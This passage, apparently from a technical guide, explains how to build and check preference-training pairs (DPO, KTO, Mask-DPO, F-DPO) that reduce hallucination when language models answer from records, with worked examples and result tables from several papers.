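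Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, faced this problem with tool calls. They listed eight common errors, such as omitting a required argument or leaving a value empty, and used a language model to add one error to each correct call. In one example, a user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The chosen answer calls one tool for each task. The rejected answer is identical except that it also passes the list tool's argument `"n": 4` to the area tool.

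During DPO training on these pairs, the gradient shrank towards zero and the log-probabilities of both answers fell. The gradient is small because the contributions from two nearly identical answers almost cancel. They cancel exactly for tokens before the first difference, as in KARMA's templates. If the model is unsure of a correct token that both answers share, DPO does nothing directly to make that token more likely. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for structured outputs such as JSON, addresses this by adding a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer's tokens where the model's confidence is low.

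Cui and colleagues switched to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which compares each answer with a reference point instead of with the other answer. For a pair, the loss is

$$\lambda_w\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\Delta(y_w)-z_0))\big]+\lambda_l\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\Delta(y_l)))\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the same log-ratio as before, and the builder sets the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, and it is treated as a constant in each training step.

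The earlier example shows how KTO differs from DPO. With both weights set to 1, $z_0$ set to 0 and log-ratios of −4 and −20, the KTO loss is about 0.72, down from 1 at the start, so KTO also permits both probabilities to fall. But leaving out the factor $\beta$, DPO's gradient gives a weight of 0.168 both to raising the chosen answer and to lowering the rejected one, while KTO's gives 0.240 to the first and 0.105 to the second. KTO therefore pushes more strongly to restore the chosen answer's lost probability.

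At the very start of training, KTO with equal weights pushes the model in the same direction as DPO. Cui and colleagues argue that KTO raises the correct token, but their argument assumes that the chosen answer already has the larger weight in the gradient. A builder can give it the larger weight by setting $\lambda_w$ above $\lambda_l$.

On five tests of tool use, KTO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for correct tools and arguments from 64.7 to 73.4 out of 100. The advantage over an existing tool model was often much smaller. Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.7 with KTO, while Hammer, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same series, scored 73.1. Cui and colleagues show DPO's failure through training curves and don't compare its final accuracy with KTO's, so it is unclear how much KTO improves on DPO.

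They did compare KTO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs a separate reward model. On one test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.2 with KTO and 4.4 with PPO. The reward model had been highly accurate at distinguishing correct calls from edited ones, but it gave a high score to an output with broken formatting and irrelevant code. Its accuracy, like the 99.7% on Ukrainian citations, applied to the two kinds of answer in its data and didn't extend to other answers a model might write.

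### Applying the loss only to the error

Another approach is to exclude from the loss the parts of an answer that don't deserve a reward or a penalty. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this sentence by sentence in *Mask-DPO*. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and used a checking model to mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. They used the answer with the highest share of correct sentences as the chosen answer and the one with the lowest share as the rejected answer.

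Ordinary DPO would reward any false sentence in the chosen answer and penalize any true sentence in the rejected one. Mask-DPO ignores both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i \in C}\Delta(s_i)-\beta\sum_{j \in E}\Delta(s'_j)\Big)$$

$C$ is the set of correct sentences in the chosen answer, $E$ is the set of incorrect sentences in the rejected answer, and $\Delta(s)$ is the log-ratio of a sentence given the text before it. In the rejected answer "Ines Varga designed the museum. It opened in 1913", only the second sentence is incorrect, so only that sentence is penalized.

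The table gives the share of statements in answers to new questions that two automatic checkers, ANAH-v2 and FactScore, marked as correct. FactScore is the more independent check because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Mask-DPO, with a document shown only while sampling chosen answers | 39.4% | 16.2% |

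The mask clearly helped, but these questions come without supporting data, so the scores measure factuality, not faithfulness. On a separate set of biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average biography contained half as many false facts, but also fewer correct ones (12.2, down from 16.8), so some of the improvement came from stating fewer facts.

The last row of the table matters most for building hallucination pairs. The model had a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers, which should have improved them, but training on the resulting pairs made the model worse. Gu and colleagues suspect this happened because the chosen and rejected answers were written from different prompts.

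This model wrote 2,224 sentences on the test, compared with 709 for the ordinary version of Mask-DPO, and most were false, so it had probably learned to give the kind of detail that a document provides even when it had no document. Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries probably did similar harm. A builder who shows the model extra evidence while it writes a chosen answer needs to include that evidence in the training input too.

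Masking whole sentences is too coarse for many structured records. In "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1913 and covers 2,400 square metres", a sentence mask would penalize the correct architect and floor area along with the wrong year. The program that made the edit already has the positions of the tokens it changed, so it can produce a finer mask with no extra work.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a mask of this kind. Their model checks a long text by splitting it into claims, searching for evidence when it is uncertain, and labelling each claim "supported" or "unsupported". After ordinary fine-tuning, they looked for cases where the model had found enough evidence but still given a wrong label. The model's output became the rejected answer. The chosen answer was a copy with the wrong labels corrected and every search, quotation and note unchanged.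 The loss counts only the label tokens, but the model still receives everything before them as input.

This gave 794 pairs. In 405, the correction changes "supported" to "unsupported", and in the other 389 it does the reverse. A model therefore can't satisfy them all by answering "unsupported" more often.

For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of unsupported claims that the model accepted fell from 38.5% to 34.2%. Its overall score, which averages performance on both labels, rose from 71.8 to 72.3. The two other models that Zheng and colleagues tried also accepted fewer unsupported claims, and their overall scores didn't fall, but Qwen2.5 had the largest reduction. These are modest gains from a small number of pairs. Zheng and colleagues don't report ordinary DPO on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed.

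A mask also doesn't stop the chosen tokens from becoming less likely. This hardly matters with two possible labels, because nearly all the probability one loses goes to the other. A year has many alternatives, so a builder who masks everything except "1931" and "1913" should also add a term that raises the probability of "1931".

Two methods use adjustable weights instead of an all-or-nothing mask. *TD-DPO* (2026) gives one weight to the tokens that differ between the answers and another to those they share. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer where penalising them would probably interfere with the preferred behaviour. Adjustable weights are most useful when a model wrote the rejected answer and nobody knows exactly which words are wrong.

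### Ordering pairs from easy to hard

A builder can also keep pairs of varying difficulty and train on the easy ones first. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, tried this with models that detect hallucinations. Each of their 17,000 pairs had a true and a false answer to a question about a passage. A separate model, MiniCheck, estimated the probability that the passage supported the false answer, and pairs with a higher probability counted as harder.

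In one example, the question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a type of throat cancer. The false answer "No, chemotherapy has no role" had a MiniCheck score of 24%, while one that described a critical role in preventing the cancer's spread scored 43%. Pandit and colleagues dropped false answers that scored below 25% and trained with DPO on the rest in order of difficulty. They compared this with selecting false answers at random, using F1 for detecting hallucinations.

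| Model | Selection of pairs | MedHallu (medical) | HaluEval (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Easy to hard | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Easy to hard | 75.9 | 75.3 |

Despite its apparent gains, the 1B model was no better than guessing after easy-to-hard training, with an accuracy of 52.7% on the medical test and 46.8% on the general one. The published scores imply that about half the answers in each test were hallucinated, so calling every answer a hallucination would give an F1 of about 66.7, higher than the model's F1 on either test.

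The 3B model did learn something, reaching accuracies of 78.2% and 76.7%. Its results also suggest that the order of the pairs and the inclusion of hard ones matter more than the removal of easy ones. When Pandit and colleagues kept the easiest pairs as well, the average F1 over the two tests fell only from 75.6 to 74.3, still well above the 66.3 for random selection. When they instead dropped the hardest pairs, those above 75%, and kept the lower cut-off, the average fell to 71.2.

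An answer labeled false that MiniCheck rates 95% likely to be supported may contain a very subtle error, or it may be correct but mislabeled. The pairs ranked hardest this way therefore most need checking by hand. These experiments train models to detect errors in other texts, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write answers from records.

### Tests for shortcuts

Some tests need no training. Zheng and colleagues replaced the labels in both answers with placeholders and checked that the remaining text was identical. Someone who builds pairs by changing a year in museum descriptions can do the same by replacing the year in both versions. Any remaining difference is either a mistake in the program or a possible shortcut.

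It also helps to compare the length, number of digits, punctuation, range of each field and frequency of each value between the chosen answers as a group and the rejected answers as a group. Comparing the largest article number in each group would have exposed the problem with the Ukrainian citations. A builder can draw wrong values in proportion to how often each value occurs in the real data, so that a familiar value isn't a clue to which answer is correct.

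A more general test is a classifier that sees the two answers but not the input. It takes four steps.

1. Put the two answers of each pair in random order.
2. Divide the pairs into training and test sets by record, so that no museum appears in both.
3. Train the classifier to say which answer is the chosen one.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test set with 50%.

With 500 test pairs, guessing will usually score between 46% and 54%. A score of 80% means that the answers alone reveal most of the labels. A large language model may get that score from a difference in style, or because it learned in training that a famous museum opened in 1931. A small classifier given only word counts and lengths can't use such facts, so if it also scores 80%, the wording reveals the labels. Using invented museums also rules out memorized facts.

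If every intact record has a partner with a changed year and reversed labels, the years by themselves can't help the classifier. Both versions of a museum's record must then go into the same set. Any score clearly above 50% points to another difference between the answers.

After training, the builder can test whether the model uses the record. A model that prefers "1931" to "1913" should reverse its preference when the year in the record changes to 1913. If the builder removes the record from the prompt, the model should do no better at picking the chosen answer than the classifier did. Breaking the results down by type of error is also useful, because a high average can hide a type that the model never learned.

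To find pairs that are too close, Razin and colleagues offer a score that a builder can compute before training. A language model produces a vector, called a hidden embedding, at each position in an answer. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors for the chosen answer and $H_l$ is the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means more similar answers. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest. Longer rejected answers tend to get higher scores, so Razin and colleagues filtered the refusal data with a version that corrects for length.

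The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict the falls. But that result comes from general chat data, where few pairs are likely to differ by a single value, so it doesn't show that such pairs are safe.

During training, the builder should plot the log-ratios of chosen and rejected answers separately, for both training and held-out pairs. If the chosen answers lose probability, the builder should check what the model writes instead. A shift from "1931" to "The museum opened in 1931" is harmless, but a shift to "1932" introduces an error.

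## How can a builder check that each pair is labelled correctly?

Tests for shortcuts compare chosen answers with rejected ones, so they assume that the labels are right. Labels can be wrong in two ways.

The rejected answer may be supported by the record. Suppose a builder asks a language model to put an error into a description of the museum, and the model changes "2,400 square metres" to "0.24 hectares". The area is the same, so training would penalize a correct answer. The chosen answer may also be unsupported. If its author knew the museum and wrote that it "opened in 1931 on the east bank of the river", training would reward a detail that isn't in the record.

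DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, so a mislabelled pair gains influence as training goes on. When the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss reaches 3 for correctly labelled pairs, a pair with its labels swapped has about twenty times their weight. If 5% of pairs have swapped labels, their combined effect cancels that of the other 95% when the number reaches $\ln 19$, about 2.94. Training can't raise the number further unless the model memorizes individual pairs.

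*PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses random swaps like these in its tests, at rates of up to 30%. Real mistakes can do more harm than random ones because they often follow a pattern. If all the mislabelled pairs are about museums with two architects, the model can learn to leave out the second architect.

### What a missing fact means

Many wrong labels come from treating a fact as false because the data don't contain it. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, describe two ways to interpret a missing fact. It is false under the *closed-world assumption* and unknown under the *open-world assumption*. The first suits a company's list of employees, and the second suits a large public knowledge base that nobody expects to be complete.

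Their example is an entry for Marie Curie that gives Poland as her country of citizenship. The correct answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. The entry also omits her Russian and French citizenships, so a builder who changes "Poland" to "France" to create a wrong answer creates a true one instead.

This is a labelling error if the prompt also includes another table that mentions her French citizenship, or if the model has to answer from memory. If the prompt contains only the entry and the model has to follow it, the label is correct, because "France" is unsupported whether or not it is true.

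The assumption also affects chosen answers, especially those that deny something or count something. The museum's record names one architect, Ines Varga.

| Question | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Did Tomas Lindqvist help design it?" | "No" | "The record names only Ines Varga" |
| "How many architects did it have?" | "One" | "The record lists one" |
| "Did it open in 1913?" | "No, in 1931" | "No, in 1931" |

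The open-world answers are accurate even if the list of architects is complete, so they are safer to label as chosen. A builder should label "No" and "One" as rejected only if the list may be incomplete. The answer in the last row is the same under both assumptions because a museum has only one opening year, and the record includes it.

A builder can therefore decide for each field whether to assume that the recorded values are complete. Razniewski and colleagues point out that a relation that can have only one value, such as place of birth, is complete once one value is recorded. For other relations, a known total can show that a list is complete. If we know that Curie advised eight students and the entry names eight, any other name is wrong.

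Some systems treat a list as complete if it has at least one value, which fails for Curie's citizenships. Combining several clues, such as whether a list has stopped growing, works better. In experiments that the survey describes, these combinations predicted completeness with an F1 of at least 90% for nine of ten relations, all except spouses.

### Plausible errors are more often true

The risk of a true "wrong" answer also depends on how the builder picks the replacement. Researchers who train models to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs have the same problem, because they make false triples by swapping entities. Most of their methods treat any triple absent from the graph as false, according to *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2025). Moon and Ko (2026), in *How Many and How Much?*, estimate the chance that a randomly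 chosen replacement is true:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{d}{N-d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values the graph records for the subject and relation, $N$ is the number of entities in the graph, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the graph includes any given true fact. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 10,000 entities, the risk is 0.01% for a relation with one recorded value and about 1% for one with 100. The formula unrealistically assumes that every true fact is equally likely to be in the graph, but it shows that relations with many recorded values are riskier to edit.

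These risks are low because a random entity is usually absurd, but a builder who wants plausible errors won't pick at random. If the graph has 200 countries, two of the 199 alternatives to Poland are true for Curie, so a random pick has about a 1% chance of being true. If the builder picks from ten European countries where a Polish scientist might have settled, and France and Russia are among them, the chance is 20%.

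*CoDEx* (2020), a test for models that complete knowledge graphs, used only plausible candidates. Each had the right type, ranked among a model's top ten predictions and was absent from the graph. The researchers labelled all the candidates for two datasets by hand, and two other people judged a random 100 as a check. Plausible edits to preference pairs need similar checks unless the field can have only one value.

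### The same citations checked against two graphs

Ovcharov measured how far an incomplete graph can distort the results. He asked four commercial models 100 Ukrainian legal questions. A program extracted the statute articles the models cited and looked up each one in a graph that links court decisions to the statutes they cite. If an article wasn't in the graph, the program counted it as invented.

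He repeated the lookup with a second version of the graph, built from the same national register about ten weeks later. The sparse version had about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions, and the dense version had 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The 400 responses were the same both times.

| Model | Citations missing from sparse graph | Citations missing from dense graph |
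|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The apparent rate of invented citations fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, although the models' outputs were the same. The ranking of the models also changed, but none of the differences between them was statistically reliable with either graph.

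In a separate check, Ovcharov examined 54 citations that the sparse graph lacked. They came from a fifth system, a legal assistant that searches court decisions before it answers. All 54 were real, according to a registry of the statutes themselves. For example, one answer about customs violations cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the chapter on that subject, and the sparse graph had none of them.

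Only four of the citations he checked were missing from the dense graph. Two were invented: Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at Article 1308. The third was a real article that no decision in the graph cites. He couldn't classify the fourth, which may be a repealed article.

A simple model of sampling explains most of the difference between the graphs. If a graph includes each citation record with probability $p$, and $k$ records cite an article, the chance that the article appears in the graph at least once is

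$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The sparse graph had roughly 0.15% as many records as the dense one. With $p = 0.0015$, an article with 1,000 citations has a 78% chance of appearing, one with 100 has a 14% chance, and one with 10 has a 1.5% chance, so rarely cited articles are the most likely to be missing. Citations aren't actually collected independently, since one decision adds several at once, but the formula predicted the sparse graph's scores to within 0.018 on average.

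If a builder labels an answer as wrong just because a sparse graph lacks it, most of the labelling errors will fall on rare but real facts. Training would then teach the model to avoid rarely cited legal articles even when they apply. It is better to reject an answer because a fact rules it out. An answer citing Article 393 of the Housing Code must be wrong because the code ends at Article 193, and the answer "1913" contradicts the museum's record, which gives 1931.

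A citation can appear in the graph and still be wrong. A program extracted the dense graph from the text of decisions, and it includes articles of the Constitution numbered above 161, even though the Constitution ends at Article 161. A real article can also be irrelevant to the case or no longer in force. Builders should also save the version of the data they checked against. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's sparse graph, so nobody can repeat the original lookup.

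### Swapping pairs that are in the wrong order

Checking matters even more when a builder starts with preference data collected by others, because annotators may prefer a confident wrong answer to a short correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* introduced F-DPO in January 2026 to correct such pairs. GPT-4o-mini first labels each answer as factual or as containing a hallucination. If the chosen answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps their "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

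The researchers applied this to a large set of general chat preferences and added answers they had deliberately corrupted using a language model. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. In another 15,000 both answers were factual, and in 10,000 both were hallucinated.

F-DPO also adds a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda(h_l-h_w)]\big)$$

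The difference $h_l - h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer has a hallucination and 0 otherwise, so the margin applies only in the first case. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a pair whose log-ratios are 50 apart has a weight of 0.007 in ordinary DPO but 0.993 with the margin. Training therefore keeps widening the gap long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. A mislabelled pair with the margin also keeps nearly its full weight, so the labels need to be more accurate than in ordinary DPO.

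The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, on held-out questions from the same pipeline.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| DPO with swaps | 28.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Margin without swaps | 15.0% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| F-DPO (both) | 8.4% | 0.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping the misordered pairs helped all three models, but for Qwen3 most of the improvement came from the margin.

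The fall from 42.4% to 8.4% probably overstates the gain in factuality. The same model labelled the training data and scored the results, so F-DPO may have trained Qwen3 to write answers that this model scores highly. On a sample, the model's scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.8). But when an answer complied with a request for a guide to breaking encryption, the model gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, Qwen3's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

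F-DPO's labelling prompt could also mislabel pairs about records. With that prompt, the judge checks facts in general without seeing a source, and counts vague or incomplete answers as hallucinations. Suppose the museum's opening year is missing from the record, the chosen answer is "The record has no opening year" and the rejected one is "1931". The judge might call the abstention incomplete and accept 1931 because it is the true year. The program would then swap a correctly labelled pair. A builder can use the same swapping rule, but the judge has to see the record and assess only whether it supports each answer.

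Pairs with two unsupported answers are also a problem, because training rewards one of the answers. F-DPO's developers argue for keeping such pairs because they can teach other qualities. Removing the pairs raised the hallucination rate for three of the five models they tested and lowered it for the other two. For a hallucination dataset, discarding these pairs or writing a new chosen answer is simpler.

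### When most of the rejected answers are right

A builder who samples rejected answers from a model can't assume they are wrong. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained models to remember new material, then used reference answers as chosen and the models' own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers to questions about long stories were correct. For questions about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's team, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's rejected answers were correct.

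One of the story questions asks how Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to the Chrysler Building. The chosen and rejected answers are both option C, that its grandeur seems hollow without other people. The chosen answer is 76 words long and ends with "Answer: C". The rejected answer is 116 words long and also writes out the text of option C. DPO would make the rejected answer less likely because of its style alone, even though it is correct.

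Removing such pairs isn't enough, because the remaining chosen and rejected answers still differ in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reverse the pairs with a correct rejected answer and give them a different weight. Let $g = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, and let $p$ be the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta g) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong,}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(-\beta g) & \text{if it is correct.}\end{cases}$$

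Suppose two of five pairs have a wrong rejected answer and three differ only in style. Then $p = 0.4$ and each reversed pair has a weight of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push the model towards the chosen style with a total weight of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it away with the same total weight, so the effects cancel. They cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

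The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about the stories, which it answered from memory.

| Preference training | Best result during training | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| DPO without the correct rejected answers | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

On the changing facts, the harm from DPO depended on how many of the rejected answers were correct. For Qwen3 8B, 87% were correct, and DPO lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 48.5%. For Gemma 4 E2B, 27% were correct, and accuracy fell by one point. Style-Debiased DPO improved both models, raising accuracy to 89.0% for Qwen3 8B and 91.6% for Gemma 4 E2B.

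However, by the end of training on the story questions with this method, 14% of the model's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. With structured data, a builder can more simply use a correct sampled answer as the chosen answer and change one of its facts to create the rejected one, so that both have the same style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara also show how much the judge's verdict depends on the information it is given. The judge marked about 11% of the rejected answers to the multiple-choice questions wrong when given only the question and the two answers, and about 33% when also given the story. The second prompt was stricter about nuance, and the score also penalized answers that shared less wording with the story, so some of the extra "errors" may be correct answers in different words, and nobody checked the judge's labels by hand.

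### Combining four kinds of check

No single check finds every mislabelled pair, so a sensible procedure starts with the cheapest and leaves the doubtful cases to people.

| Check | What it compares | Example of a mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Each value with its field | A chosen answer says "Varga founded the museum", but the record names her as architect |
| Entailment model | Each claim with the closest facts | A chosen answer wrongly calls the museum the oldest in a long table |
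| Language-model judge | The whole answer with the whole record | A chosen answer says "1931", which the judge remembers, but the record says 1913 |
| Human sample | A few hundred pairs with their records | A mistake that affects one pair in a thousand |

*Exact lookup* works best for pairs that a program edited. The program can confirm that the original value is in the right field and that the new value isn't there in another form. Converting dates and units to a standard format first would catch the "0.24 hectares" example. For an abstention, the program checks that the field is empty and the value doesn't appear elsewhere. If the field can have several values and may be incomplete, the pair needs further checks.

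An *entailment model* estimates whether one text implies another, so it can recognize a supported claim even when the wording differs. The source should entail every claim in the chosen answer, but not every claim in the rejected one. These models work less well on long inputs. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) shortens the input by turning both the source and the answer into triples and comparing each answer triple only with the most similar source triples. This helps, but it can leave out a relevant fact. For example, checking that a museum is the oldest requires every row of the table, so a database query is a better test for that kind of claim.

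A *language-model judge* can assess claims that depend on several fields. The builder should give it the record and one answer at a time, without the label, and have it name the field that supports each claim. To test whether the judge relies on memory, the builder can change the years in some records and check whether it still accepts answers that give the real years. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the errors, since a model may overlook its own mistakes. It should also differ from the model that will score the trained model.

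People should then read the pairs on which the automatic checks disagree. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) cleaned up fact-checking benchmarks this way. Language models flagged doubtful items, and five of the researchers reviewed them by hand, correcting wrong labels and moving ambiguous items to a separate dataset. Ambiguous pairs are best left out of training, because either label would be arbitrary.

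People need to read a random sample of the pairs that passed the automatic checks, as well as the flagged pairs, because some mistakes will pass every check. If they find no errors in 300 sampled pairs, the builder can be about 95% confident that the error rate among the pairs that passed is below 1%. In a dataset of 45,000 such pairs, that still allows up to 450 wrong labels. The sample should include enough pairs of each kind of edit, because a kind that makes up 2% of the data would supply only about six of the 300. If several mistakes have the same cause, the builder should fix the program and regenerate every affected pair, since correcting only the sampled ones would leave the rest in the training data.

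## How should the different kinds of pairs be combined?

If all the pairs in a dataset are of one kind, a model can learn a bad habit from it even when every label is correct, because a single fixed behaviour may satisfy every pair.

| Pairs in the dataset | Habit that satisfies them all | Where the habit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intact records only | Always answer, from memory if necessary | The year in the record differs from memory, or is missing |
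| Altered records only | Always take an answer from the input | The year is missing, so the model gives the year of the last renovation |
| Incomplete records only | Always abstain | The record has the year |

Mixing the kinds of pairs prevents this. NVIDIA, for example, mixed three categories of samples with and without tools. But the mix has to include the right comparisons.

### Three versions of one record

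Suppose the museum's record has an intact version that gives 1931, an altered one that gives 1913 and an incomplete one that gives no year. If the model's job is to report the record, each version has one right answer and two wrong ones, so the three versions make six pairs.

| Record | Chosen answer | Rejected answers, one per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "1931" | "1913"; "The record has no opening year" |
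| Altered | "1913" | "1931"; "The record has no opening year" |
| Incomplete | "The record has no opening year" | "1931"; "1913" |

Every comparison between two answers appears once in each direction, so a model that ignores the record can't improve on all the pairs together. The same is true when only the intact and altered records are used. The abstention is the rejected answer in two of the six pairs, which guards against over-refusal.

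### Does the standard loss require the context?

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Blindness in DPO* that the DPO loss never requires the context to change the model's preference. The loss rewards a wide gap between the two answers, whatever the cause. Suppose the number inside $\sigma$ for "1931" over "1913" is 2 whether or not the prompt includes the intact record. The loss on the pair is then only 0.127, although the record contributes nothing to the preference.

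Their August 2026 experiments use models that describe images. Each input has an image, a question and an accurate caption. Let $m(x)$ be the number inside $\sigma$ for the full input, and $m(x')$ the same number without the caption. The difference,

$$\mathrm{CPG} = m(x) - m(x'),$$

is the *contextual preference gain*. It measures how much the caption strengthens the preference for the right answer. After training with DPO or either of two related methods, the gain was close to zero on most of 2,000 training examples. Models with a higher gain also hallucinated less.

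"Blindness" is a slightly misleading name for this, because both terms measure change from the reference model. The gain is zero before training even if the starting model uses captions well. A gain near zero after training means the caption matters about as much as it did before.

To increase the gain, Ko and colleagues add two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m(x)) - \lambda_c \log\sigma\big(m(x)-m(x')\big) - \lambda_u \log\sigma(m(x'))$$

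The term with $\lambda_c$ rewards a stronger preference for the right answer with the caption than without it. A model could satisfy this term by getting worse without the caption, so the term with $\lambda_u$ rewards preferring the right answer there too. Both weights are between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\lambda_c = 0.5$ and $\lambda_u = 0.3$, the loss is 0.512 if the preference strength is 2 both with and without the caption, and 0.370 if it is 2 with the caption and 0.5 without.

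The table gives hallucination rates on two tests of image descriptions.

| Training | Qwen2-VL 2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL 2B, AMBER | LLaVA-1.5 7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5 7B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 35.5% | 52.7% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 6.0% | 39.9% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| DPO with captions | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| Modified loss | 1.6% | 16.1% | 4.8% | 13.8% |

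Adding captions to ordinary DPO made a much bigger difference than changing the loss. The two new terms helped only in combination. For Qwen on Object HalBench, the $\lambda_c$ term alone raised the rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the $\lambda_u$ term alone raised it to 3.3%. The modified loss had a larger advantage when captions were unreliable. With captions masked with a probability of 0.5 during training, the rate was 13.0% with DPO and 8.4% with the modified loss.

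The $\lambda_u$ term makes sense for images, because the image still supports the right answer after the caption is gone. Removing a museum's record removes all the evidence, so the same term would reward answering "1931" from memory. Someone working with records would have to replace the term with pairs that reward abstention. The paper's text-only experiment removes the user's question and measures the general quality of answers, so it doesn't test this case.

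When the dataset includes altered records, ordinary DPO already has the effect that the $\lambda_c$ term is meant to produce. If the number for "1931" over "1913" is 2 on the intact record and −2 on the altered one, the loss is low on both pairs, and changing the record has shifted the preference by 4. The argument about blindness therefore applies to datasets that show each question with only one context, not to the six museum pairs.

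### Two opposite errors

An earlier method, *KnowPO* (August 2024), balanced two kinds of pair that push a model in opposite directions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave models four passages with each question and described two errors. *Contextual ignorance* is ignoring a passage that has the answer, and *contextual overinclusion* is taking a wrong answer from the passages.

One of the example questions asks for the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model's answer from memory is "Joe Biden". If a passage names Kamala Harris as the candidate, answering "Joe Biden" is contextual ignorance, and answering "Mark Kelly", whom the passage lists as a possible running mate, is overinclusion. If the passages cover only the 1968 election, "Hubert Humphrey" is overinclusion and "Joe Biden" is the chosen answer. For a system that should answer only from its input,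 the chosen answer in this second case would be an abstention.

Pairs against ignorance train the model to use the passages, while pairs with irrelevant passages train it to disregard them. The researchers varied the ratio of the first kind to the second from 0.2 to 5 with Baichuan2 7B. As the ratio rose, the model used helpful passages more often but also copied more from irrelevant ones. Moving the ratio away from 1 in either direction brought diminishing gains on one measure and larger losses on the other, so they kept it at about 1.

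An uneven mix is risky, possibly because a model can lower its DPO loss just by learning which opening phrase to prefer. The answers in these pairs open with a stock phrase to the effect that the supplied knowledge was useful or that it didn't answer the question. In a 5:1 mix, a model that uses only this phrase can be right on five pairs out of six, which lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.451. In an even mix, using only the phrase doesn't lower the loss.

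The table shows how often the models followed a helpful passage and how often they kept their own answer when the passages were irrelevant.

| Model and training | Followed a helpful passage | Kept own answer with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 7B, untrained | 43.5% | 9.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 80.6% | 38.8% |
| The same, without matching answer lengths | 54.5% | 43.5% |
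| Llama 2 13B, untrained | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 76.1% | 44.6% |

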